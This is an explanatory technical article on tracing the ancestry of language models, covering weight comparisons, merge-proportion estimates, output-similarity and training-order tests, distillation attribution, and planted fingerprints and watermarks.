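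This distance doesn't show which model came from the other, but it can expose a wrong label. The test set for *AWM* lists one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. Ritch measured a distance of 1.567 between the two, then found that the Nemotron model's own card names a different parent. However, a large distance doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.565 against Llama 3.1 8B, although Meta made it by pruning the 8B model and then training the pruned model at length on larger models' outputs.

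### Finding the parent with a third model

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the best results so far on deciding which of two models is the parent. The method adds a third model from the same family, called a witness. For each candidate, it measures the angle between the directions to the other candidate and to the witness.

In the earlier example, suppose B is the parent of A and C. From B at (0, 0), the directions to A and C are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From A at (1, 0), the directions to B and C are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.71. The method chooses the candidate with the lower cosine as the parent, because that is where the two lines of training separate.

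Real models behave similarly because separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in almost unrelated directions. Across 176 language models from 16 families, the average cosine was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs, compared with 74.4% for MoTHer's kurtosis rule and 50% for guessing. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. The method also found the base model in 15 of the 16 families, compared with three for MoTHer, and a version based on singular values found it in all 16.

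Most errors came from pairs in which the child had changed much less than the witness, or in which the two had changed in similar directions. The method also depends on the shape of the family. If A had been B's parent and B had been C's parent, the angles would be the same, and the method would wrongly choose B as A's parent.

Li and colleagues' program works well on public families because most of the tested models came directly from the base model. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it on complicated family trees or against deliberate tampering. They recovered the order of five chains of three successive fine-tunes, but they gave the program the base model in each case. They also checked its results against the parents declared on Hugging Face.

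### Building a tree from output probabilities

Some companies let customers see the probabilities a model gives to chosen text, but not its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to build a family tree of models. Its method, TRACE-Edge, relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model gives to its training examples. A child model starts with its parent's weights, so it also starts with its parent's gains, and it usually keeps much of them after training on another task.

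Suppose x is a question from the training data and y is its answer. The method gives model m the question and measures how well it predicts each token of the answer, given the tokens before it:

Sₘ(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log pₘ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. To compare m with a possible parent f on a task τ, the method averages the difference over a set of examples, P:

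δτ(f → m) = (1/|P|) Σ (Sₘ(x, y) − S_f(x, y))

If f gives every correct token a probability of 0.2 and m gives it 0.3, δ is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. Swapping the models gives −0.41, so this measure has a direction.

If f is the true parent, m should have improved on one task, the one used in its own fine-tuning, and stayed about the same on the others. TRACE-Edge scores each possible parent by how closely it fits this pattern:

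score = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences, and δ_min is the lowest. Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths problems and then trains the result on translation. In a simplified case where each round of training adds 0.5 on its own task and changes nothing else, the possible parents of the translation model would score as follows.

| Possible parent | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
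|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maths model (the true parent) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate fine-tune of the base on summaries | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The translation model's own child, trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

TRACE-Edge calculates a score for every ordered pair of models, then uses the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the highest total.

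Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees they had made from Llama and Qwen models, 20 with seven models and five with nine. When the method used examples from the actual training data, it found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. Assuming that every model came directly from the base model would be right 32% of the time. A simpler method that linked models with similar predictions was right 62% of the time.

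A second method, TRACE-Set, did even better, at 84%. It estimates which tasks each model has learned since the base model, then looks for a parent that has learned all but one of them. Unlike TRACE-Edge, it needs a threshold, which the researchers chose using other trees whose structure they knew.

Both methods did much worse on new examples of the same tasks. TRACE-Edge fell to 56% and TRACE-Set to 50%, while the similarity method scored 51%. On trees that started from the 8-billion-weight Llama model, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents. The methods seem to detect how well a model fits particular training examples more than how well it has learned the task, and a child keeps less of its parent's advantage on new examples.

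TRACE-Edge also assumes that the user knows the base model and every task used for fine-tuning, that no model is missing from the tree, and that none is a merge. If the base model is unknown, Ogawa and colleagues can estimate it. They identified it in 22 of 25 trees using training examples and in 15 using new examples.

A company checking a contractor's work might meet all these conditions, since it could have supplied the training data itself, but someone investigating a stranger's model usually wouldn't. Missing models are also common. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models they identified on Hugging Face had disappeared from the site. Weights are a much better guide when they are available. In these same trees, linking models by the distance between their weights recovered every link, and knowing the base model then gives the direction of each one.

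### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

Any method that builds trees must leave out at least one parent of every merge. The MoTHer paper tested merges separately by averaging the weights of three unrelated image models in pairs, fine-tuning the results, and comparing them by cosine similarity with fine-tunes of each original. The cosines identified both parents every time, but not how much each contributed. A half-and-half merge had cosines of 0.976 and 0.192 with its parents, probably because one parent had much larger weights.

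Bin Adil and Aamir developed a way to recover the proportions, which they include in modelDNA. Most merging programs make each weight of the new model a weighted sum, or nearly so, of the corresponding weights in its parents:

merge ≈ α₁ × parent₁ + α₂ × parent₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

Suppose a base model has the weights (1.00, 2.00), its two fine-tunes have (1.10, 2.00) and (1.00, 2.20), and a merge of the fine-tunes has (1.03, 2.14). Subtracting the base weights gives a change of (0.10, 0) for the first fine-tune, (0, 0.20) for the second and (0.03, 0.14) for the merge. The merge has 0.03/0.10 of the first fine-tune's change and 0.14/0.20 of the second's, so the proportions are 0.3 and 0.7.

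A real model has far more weights than unknown proportions, and no set of proportions fits them all exactly. ModelDNA uses least squares, which finds the proportions with the smallest total squared error. It can do this from its usual samples of the weights, because the samples combine in the same proportions as the complete weights.

The requirement that the proportions add up to 1 is essential because it lets the program subtract the base, as in the example, and compare only the changes, which usually point in very different directions. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base, with cosines of 0.99 or more between them. Without the requirement, the program would have to distinguish nearly identical lists, and tiny errors could change the answer completely.

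Some merging methods only approximate a weighted sum. Slerp follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line, but the difference is tiny for parents this similar. DARE randomly discards some of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, which adds noise to individual weights but leaves the average proportions about the same.

Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, so finding proportions doesn't prove that a model is a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir measure what fraction of the error left by the best single parent disappears when the program uses a mixture. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge and around 0.4 for a merge that someone later fine-tuned. An ordinary fine-tune with no second parent can score about 0.25, so the program reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

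ModelDNA was tested on merges whose makers had published the recipes. One of these, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B in proportions that vary by layer. ModelDNA estimated overall proportions of 0.644 and 0.356, and this mixture fit the merged model with 78% less error than the better single parent. It then fitted each layer separately. Its estimates for the attention tables had a correlation of 0.999 with the published recipe, and no layer was off by more than 0.048. For the feed-forward tables, the correlation was 0.970. The only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents were almost identical, so the proportions hardly mattered.

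Monarch-7B is a DARE merge of three models. Its maker combined them in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the program labelled the result ambiguous because the estimated mixture removed only 0.219 of the error. DARE had discarded about 40% of each parent's changes, which created noise about as large as the changes themselves. Two of the parents had also changed in almost the same way (correlation 0.987), so the program warned that it might have divided their shares wrongly.

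The proportions were correct, but an ordinary fine-tune could have produced a similar improvement in fit. Lowering the threshold enough to certify Monarch would make the program misclassify some ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest that a later version could look for the distinctive noise pattern that DARE leaves.

The user also has to supply the right list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch. When the list included Monarch, modelDNA gave it a proportion of 1.000 and gave the wrong candidates almost nothing. When the list had only more distant ancestors, the program gave one of them 0.44. It didn't report a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions could easily think AlphaMonarch was a merge of the models listed. The program also rejects merges that stack layers from different models, because their layers no longer correspond to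 those of any one parent.

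## Identifying a model that can only be queried

A company can build a product on someone else's model without publishing any files. Customers send text through a website or an API (a connection between programs) and get back the model's answers. The weights stay on the company's servers, so outsiders can't compare them with another model's. Ogawa and colleagues describe a similar problem between business partners. A firm pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular base model but receives only API access. The firm then wants to check that the contractor used that base and still uses it after each update.

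An investigator can learn more from an API that returns the model's probabilities for individual tokens along with the text (gray-box access) than from one that returns only text (black-box access). The operator may add hidden instructions to each request or filter the answers, so even an exact copy of a model can behave differently from the original.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest test is to give two models the same unfinished texts and count how often they continue with the same token. A fine-tuned model usually still favors many of the same tokens as its parent, so the two should agree often. But unrelated models also agree on predictable text, such as "To be or not to", which almost any model will continue with "be".

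Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how much agreement is normal using control models, which have similar ability but can't be the suspect's ancestors. They send every model the same short random prompts, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation. For the possible parent and each control, they calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the model's next token matches the suspect's. They report a link only if the possible parent's μ is significantly higher than every control's.

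Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The standard test for comparing two shares is:

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

T is the number of prompts and m is the average of the two shares. Here z is 0.1/0.0213, or about 4.7. A gap this large would arise from luck in the choice of prompts less than once in 500,000 tries. If the control had matched on 390 prompts, z would be 0.46, too small for the test to show a link.

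Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling more than 600 Hugging Face models, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real links. They got similar results with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

The results depend heavily on the controls. The second collection included specialised models for fields such as medicine and coding. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links reported in that collection were real. Two coding models may agree with each other more than with any general chatbot, even if neither descends from the other.

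The z-test rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but two models can also agree because they learned from similar data. Adding prompts doesn't solve this. In the second collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported links that were real from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test also picks up weak similarities unrelated to ancestry.

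*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem. EleutherAI trained two research models, Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped, in separate runs on two versions of the Pile, a text collection. They gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts. A real fine-tune of Pythia-1.4b matched it on only 77.1%, and ten models from other families matched it on 49–65%. The test would therefore classify the two independent Pythia models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000.

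Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, which may have increased the agreement between models trained on it. Nikolić and colleagues used random prompts, but they warn that similar training data can cause false matches. A control model trained on the same data would help, but an investigator often doesn't know what data a private model's developer used.

### Family resemblance without shared weights

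Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare many models at once with a formula from population genetics. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. The similarity between two models is:

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues prompt g with a, and the sums cover all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is only one prompt. The first model continues it with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, and the second always continues it with "red". S is then 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. Yax and colleagues convert S to a distance, −log S, and use the distances to draw a tree.

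In testing, 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model, gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. Models can split the same word into different tokens, so the comparison uses the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token.

The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, and the method correctly reconstructed the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. But it mixed together models from the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, which have different developers. Yax and colleagues point out that some of these developers had trained on versions of the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl.

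Chat services add their own markers to each prompt, so the models behind them receive slightly different text. Only 14 of the 45 closed models could be compared directly with the open ones. Like the distance between two models' weights, this distance can't show which model is the parent.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how the similarity between two models' outputs varies with how the models are related. They gave 32 models 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens, for example, have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Some models tend to list the same common tokens whatever the prompt, so the researchers also calculated a corrected score by subtracting the overlap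 between lists for different prompts.

| How the two models are related | Overlap | Corrected overlap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A fine-tune and its base model | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes of one model family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known link | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

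Models with the same training data but no shared weights were, on average, more alike than a fine-tune and its base. Each average comes from only three pairs, but further comparisons also suggest that shared data makes models more alike. Cerebras trained its own models on the Pile with a different tokenizer. Their final outputs had a corrected overlap of 0.35 with those of the Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for unrelated pairs.

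Shared knowledge of the right answers doesn't fully explain this similarity. Two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base models of five models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company had fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its own reasoning model. The true base ranked first among 33 candidates for one model and second for the other four. The candidates that beat it were close relatives, such as the chat version of the same base. The method can therefore produce a good shortlist, and Wu and colleagues recommend using it for that.

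These scores came from a late internal layer, which an API doesn't normally reveal, but scores from the final output worked slightly better. They were higher for a pair from the same family than for a pair from different families 90% of the time. This fell to 87% with only the five most likely tokens, which some APIs provide.

### Testing for the original's training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar data by testing for the order of the training data, which is specific to one training run. A language model usually predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, because later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training. A fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern.

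Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's service runs on a copy of its model. The developer takes passages from its own training data, measures how probable the rival's model finds each one, and checks whether later passages tend to score higher. The statistic is:

φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ) − log p₀(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its position in the training order, and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the rival's model assigns to that passage. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the developer subtracts the score from an independent reference model, p₀. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which Zhu and colleagues used to compare the order of hidden units.

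Suppose the developer tests five passages, numbered 1 to 5 in training order, and their scores rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from lowest to highest. Four passages are one place out of position, so the correlation ρ is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. Five passages can come in 120 orders, and eight of these give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07. Real tests use far more passages, so they can detect weaker patterns. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of 0.02 would have a p-value below one in a billion. The correlations in the study were typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

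The p-value is exact because developers normally shuffle their training data at random. If the rival's model is independent, the order of the developer's data had no effect on it, so the real order is no more likely to match the scores than any other. The p-value is the share of possible orders that match at least as well, and the developer can calculate it without knowing what data the rival used.

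Even a rival that trained on exactly the same data would have shuffled it differently. For example, the agreement test got two Pythia models wrong, but testing Pythia-1.4b against the other model's training order gave a p-value of 0.15, and the reverse comparison gave 0.96.

A match also gives some evidence of which model was derived from the other, because if the developer had secretly started from the rival's model, the developer's later training could not have left a trace in the rival's existing weights.

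Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia models and of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results were for fine-tunes of Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, one of the smallest sizes tested. These fine-tunes had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The typical probability they gave to the correct next token was between 1 in 90 and 1 in 270, compared with about 1 in 20 for their base models. Someone could hide a copy this way, but the copy would perform much worse.

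The pattern can also survive a lot of further training. After OLMo 7B had trained on another 544 billion tokens, testing for the order of its first pass through the data still gave a p-value below one in 10 billion. The test also showed that the model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped was probably mislabelled, because it showed no sign of the deduplicated data's order but matched the original data's order with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

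These results partly depend on having a good reference model. For one Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, testing 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was a very similar model trained on almost the same data in a different order. With Llama 3 8B as the reference, the p-value was 0.008, and with no reference it was 0.21. Many developers won't have a reference that similar to the model they want to trace.

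The test works best when the API gives the probability of any text the developer submits. If it returns only text, the developer can submit the start of a training passage and check whether the model's next token is correct. For OLMo 7B, one try on each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test on 64 million tokens would have cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's smaller models. That is cheap for a company in a licence dispute, but the service's operator might notice millions of strange queries and block them.

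### Working from text alone

Sometimes the investigator can't query the model, for instance when the only evidence is a social media account's posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two ways to look for traces of the training order in text.

The first method relies on models repeating phrases from recent training data more often than phrases from older data. The investigator searches the training data for strings of up to eight tokens that also appear in the suspect text, then checks whether later batches of data have more matches. The paper says this takes several hundred thousand tokens of suspect text, but the detailed results suggest that it often takes more. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. Most accounts post far less text than this. The researchers suggest using the method to estimate how much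 of a whole platform's text comes from a particular model.

The second way needs much less text but more computing. The developer goes back to a saved checkpoint from late in training and repeats the rest of the run several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. It then measures how probable the suspect text is under the original model and under each retrained copy:

z = (original's score − copies' average score) / copies' standard deviation

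A high z means the text fits the original unusually well. In tests on tiny models trained on short stories, the researchers repeated the last 2% of training and got p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens. These p-values are approximate, because exact ones would require far more retraining.

A larger test used three versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In the tests on tiny models, the method lost its power once a copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original run used.

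### Who can run the training-order test

All of these tests need the original model's training data in training order, or at least a random sample of it with each passage's position in that order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published this information, but most developers don't release their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite worries about copyright claims and competition as reasons. For most open-weight models, only the developer can run these tests, and an outsider has to compare outputs instead.

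A developer that runs the test privately also has to convince other people of the result. A dishonest developer could query a rival's model, sort passages by the probabilities it gives them, and present that list as its own training order. Publishing a hash of the order before the rival's model appears would prevent this. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who can't share everything could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in their data.

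The tests do have an advantage over the secret responses that some developers plant in their models, because they work even if the developer didn't prepare for a dispute, as long as the developer shuffled the data and kept a record.

### Ancestry through distillation

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a distilled model, like Alpaca. Its weights come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. A weight test should link it to the Qwen model and show no link to R1. That result is correct for the weights, but it doesn't help a company whose terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs.

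General output tests may not detect a model's teacher. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1. The four models distilled from R1 didn't stand out as a group (p = 0.13), and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't one of them, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 more often than any of them. R1's influence was visible only when a distilled model was compared with the same model before distillation. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts before distillation and 79% after.

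Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, look for traces of the teacher in the student's sentence structure. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–verb. It builds an average profile for each possible teacher, drops the 15% of patterns that differ least between teachers, and measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

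SCOUT then adjusts for teachers whose style is close to everyone's. Suppose a student's distance is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.32 from teacher B. The other candidates average 0.31 from A and 0.42 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The adjusted scores are:

A: (0.30 − 0.31) / 0.05 = −0.2

B: (0.32 − 0.42) / 0.05 = −2.0

The student is slightly closer to A, but it is much closer to B than other models are, so SCOUT chooses B.

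The main test used 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. SCOUT picked R1 as the teacher for all 12, on both mathematical and conversational prompts, and correctly rejected R1 for the two Qwen models from before distillation. An older method, DistillDetect, compares a student's token probabilities with those of an earlier version of the model. On mathematical prompts, it also identified all 12 when given the version from before distillation, but only three when given a version that had already been distilled. An investigator could easily use the wrong version if the model is poorly documented.

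The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because all 12 models had the same teacher and came from just two students, and R1 was always on the list of candidates. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test on newly distilled models, in which SCOUT could return no match. It identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, it returned no match for every student in both groups. That is encouraging, but a method that wrongly named a teacher 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 19 students.

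SCOUT was much less accurate at naming the exact teacher when the list included that teacher's close relatives. Further fine-tuning can also erase the signs of an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used its outputs, and that a match isn't conclusive without other evidence.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would suit a company that suspects a public model was distilled from its own. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes a test for mixture-of-experts models that only requires querying the teacher and the student.

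An investigator can also look for particular questions in the training data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, found that a distilled model tends to be more certain of its answer when the question was part of its distillation data. They look at roughly the first 300 tokens of the answer and calculate:

score = (1/E) Σ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^α

Here pᵢ is the probability of each token, τ is a high reference probability, E is the number of tokens with probabilities below τ, and α adjusts the weight of small shortfalls. For example, if τ is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5, the last two fall short by 0.2 and 0.4. With α set to 1, the score is the average of these shortfalls, 0.3. A low score suggests that the model has seen the question.

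In a test on a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights, a question from the training data scored lower than a new one about 92% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new questions, the method detected 47% of the training questions. A company could use this to check whether a suspicious customer's past questions turned up in a rival's training data. It would need token probabilities from the rival's model, and a match wouldn't show whose model had written the answers.

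## Marks planted in the weights before release

Besides the traces that training leaves by accident, which the earlier tests look for, a developer who expects copying can plant a mark in a model before releasing it. One kind of mark, a planted fingerprint, is a secret prompt that the model answers with a set response. The owner sends the prompt to a suspicious service, and if the set response comes back, the service probably runs on a copy of the owner's model. The other kind, a watermark, slightly changes the word choices in everything the model writes, so the owner can test a piece of text, such as a social media post, without access to the model that wrote it.

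The best marks of both kinds work well on unmodified copies but are much less reliable once others have merged or fine-tuned the model.

### Secret prompts and responses

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the basic method. Before release, the publisher fine-tunes the model until it has memorised a secret prompt, x, and its response, y. To check another model later, the publisher sends it x and sees whether it returns y. This works even through an API that returns only text.

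The prompts that trigger these fingerprints can look strange, which makes them easy to block. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict. The fingerprint prompts had an average perplexity of 1,048 on a Llama 3 model, compared with 48 for the ordinary instructions in Alpaca's training data. The secret response can also disappear when a service adds hidden instructions to each request. In one test, an instruction to answer courteously cut its probability to below 4%.

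A dishonest company could also make a false claim by asking a rival's model thousands of questions, picking out an unusual answer and saying that it had planted that answer.

### Preventing false ownership claims

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, deal with false claims by letting a hash function choose the responses. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q, the owner calculates:

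response number = Hash(q, followed by all ten questions and all 256 responses) mod 256

The hash is a very large number, and "mod 256" means the remainder after dividing it by 256. If the remainder is 41, the model has to learn response 41. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that each question gives the claimed response. A false claimant can't pick a response to match what a model already outputs, and changing a single letter in any question or response reshuffles all ten pairings.

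Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if the suspect model gives the expected answer to at least two of the ten questions. Models without the fingerprint gave the expected answer less than once in 1,000 tries, so the chance that one would pass by accident is about 1 in 22,000. A copy that gives the expected answer to each question 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

That protects better against coincidence than against a persistent liar. The chance of guessing all ten responses is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, but a claimant needs only two and could try tens of thousands of question lists until one fit the model's existing answers. An owner can rule this out by publishing a hash of the questions and responses before releasing the model, much as a developer could commit to its training order. Requiring five correct answers would also help, because an unrelated model would then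 pass less than once in a trillion tries, while an unmodified copy would still pass more than 99.9% of the time. A heavily fine-tuned copy might fail, however.

Fingerprints can also show which model came first. Suppose a company publishes a fingerprinted model, a start-up fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and someone else copies the start-up's version. Both firms can find their fingerprints in the copy. The start-up's model also contains both fingerprints, but the company's model contains only its own, so the company's model must be older.

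To make the responses last, Russinovich and colleagues train the model on each question with many different hidden instructions and with random tokens before and after the question. They also include ordinary questions with the model's original answers, to change the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. After this training, questions made of random tokens kept working at over 99% strength under instructions such as "always answer like a pirate". Questions in natural English, which are harder to filter out, averaged 83%.

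The training took about eight minutes for the base version of Llama 3 8B and up to ten hours for the chat version, using eight data-centre processors. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%. The largest fall was 6.2%, on a set of maths problems. The base model also became much better at following instructions, probably because it had seen so many during fingerprinting.

### Memorised news articles

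Xu and colleagues propose EverTracer, in which the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news articles and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them, rather than testing for a secret response. The prompts look like normal text, so a service is unlikely to block them, but the check works only if the service returns token probabilities.

A model that has memorised an article finds its exact wording more probable than slightly different wordings. For each article x, the owner makes ten altered versions, x′, by replacing 30% of the tokens with similar ones, and calculates:

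drop = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

As in the training-order test, the owner uses a reference model to correct for text that would have a high probability under any model. Here the owner trains the reference model on 1,000 similar articles, measures how much altering an article lowers its log-probability under each model, and subtracts the reference model's drop from the suspect model's. If the drop is 40 in the suspect model and 25 in the reference model, the difference is 15, which suggests that the suspect model has memorised the article.

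Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of articles the model had never seen. On unmodified copies of four models, it flagged 97–100% of the planted articles. Planting articles from the XSum collection caused almost no loss of general ability across 16 benchmarks, while planting articles from AG News caused a more noticeable loss. Both collections are public, so the test might also flag the articles in an unrelated model whose developer had trained on them. An owner could avoid this by planting unpublished text.

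The next table shows the percentage of planted prompts or articles that still worked after Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

| Fingerprint | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprint | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Chain & Hash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EverTracer, AG News | 90 | 79 | 18 | 19 |
| EverTracer, XSum | 93 | 96 | 15 | 96 |

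Even EverTracer's lowest scores are useful evidence of ancestry. An unrelated model should recognise about five of the 100 articles, and if the articles behave independently, it would reach 15 only about once in 7,000 tries. A score of zero for a secret response, by contrast, provides no evidence of ancestry.

The zeros for Chain & Hash conflict with its developers' results. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the same Alpaca data, Russinovich and colleagues could still verify the fingerprint, usually within six attempts, although the worst case took 270. Xu and colleagues measured how often the prompts worked, while Russinovich and colleagues measured how many attempts gave a 99% chance of two correct responses, so a response that appeared only occasionally could still pass. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier version of the method, which may not have included all the training meant to make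 the fingerprint last. An owner can't rely on either result until someone tests both methods in the same way.

### A different mark for each recipient

A fingerprint in the weights would be copied along with them, unlike the identifier that might have exposed the LLaMA leaker. A company that sends a model to 50 approved researchers could plant a different set of secret questions in each copy. If a copy leaked, the company would try all 50 sets, and the one that worked would show whose copy it was. The recipient might not be the leaker, since someone could have stolen the copy.

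This requires a separate training run and file for each recipient, so it doesn't suit a public download. The marks should survive the usual conversion to a smaller format. Storing models at 8 bits per weight weakened Russinovich and colleagues' fingerprints by less than 2.5%.

If recipients never cooperate, ten questions per copy are enough, and the company won't run out of different questions. The difficulty is that recipients can compare their copies and look for differences. Russinovich and colleagues' answer is to give every pair of copies at least two fingerprints in common, which a comparison of those two copies wouldn't reveal. N copies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the company needs:

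fingerprints in total = 2 × N(N − 1)/2 = N(N − 1)

Ten recipients require 90 fingerprints in total, and 100 require 9,900. Each copy needs only the two it shares with each of the other copies, or 2(N − 1) for N recipients, which is 198 for 100 recipients and 1,998 for 1,000.

Models may be able to hold that many fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues trained up to 100 questions into one model, and they cite a method by Nasery and colleagues that plants thousands. But the earlier totals cover only pairs of recipients. To guard against groups of three, the company would also need fingerprints shared by each set of three copies, and the number needed would rise much faster.

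### A watermark made of random noise

Fingerprints don't help when the only evidence is a piece of text. A company can watermark text as its own model generates it, as the Stanford group did with Alpaca, but anyone who has the weights can skip that step. The owner of an open model therefore has to build the watermark into the weights.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, do this by adding random noise to one of the model's feed-forward tables:

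θ′ = θ + ξ

Here θ is the list of original weights in the table. The owner draws ξ, a list of the same length, from a bell curve with mean zero and a small standard deviation, σ. The owner publishes the model with θ′ and keeps ξ secret as the key.

To test a text y, written in reply to a prompt x, the owner first calculates the gradient, g. For each weight in the table, g gives the rate at which the text's log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. The owner then calculates:

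ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ |g|)

The numerator is the sum of each number in ξ times the matching number in g. This sum is roughly how much the secret noise raised the log-probability of the text. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, so the sum is usually positive for text from the watermarked model.

If a person or another model wrote the text, it is unrelated to ξ, so the positive and negative products mostly cancel. Dividing their sum by σ|g|, where |g| is the length of g, gives ψ. For such text, ψ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The p-value is the share of the area under that curve to the right of ψ.

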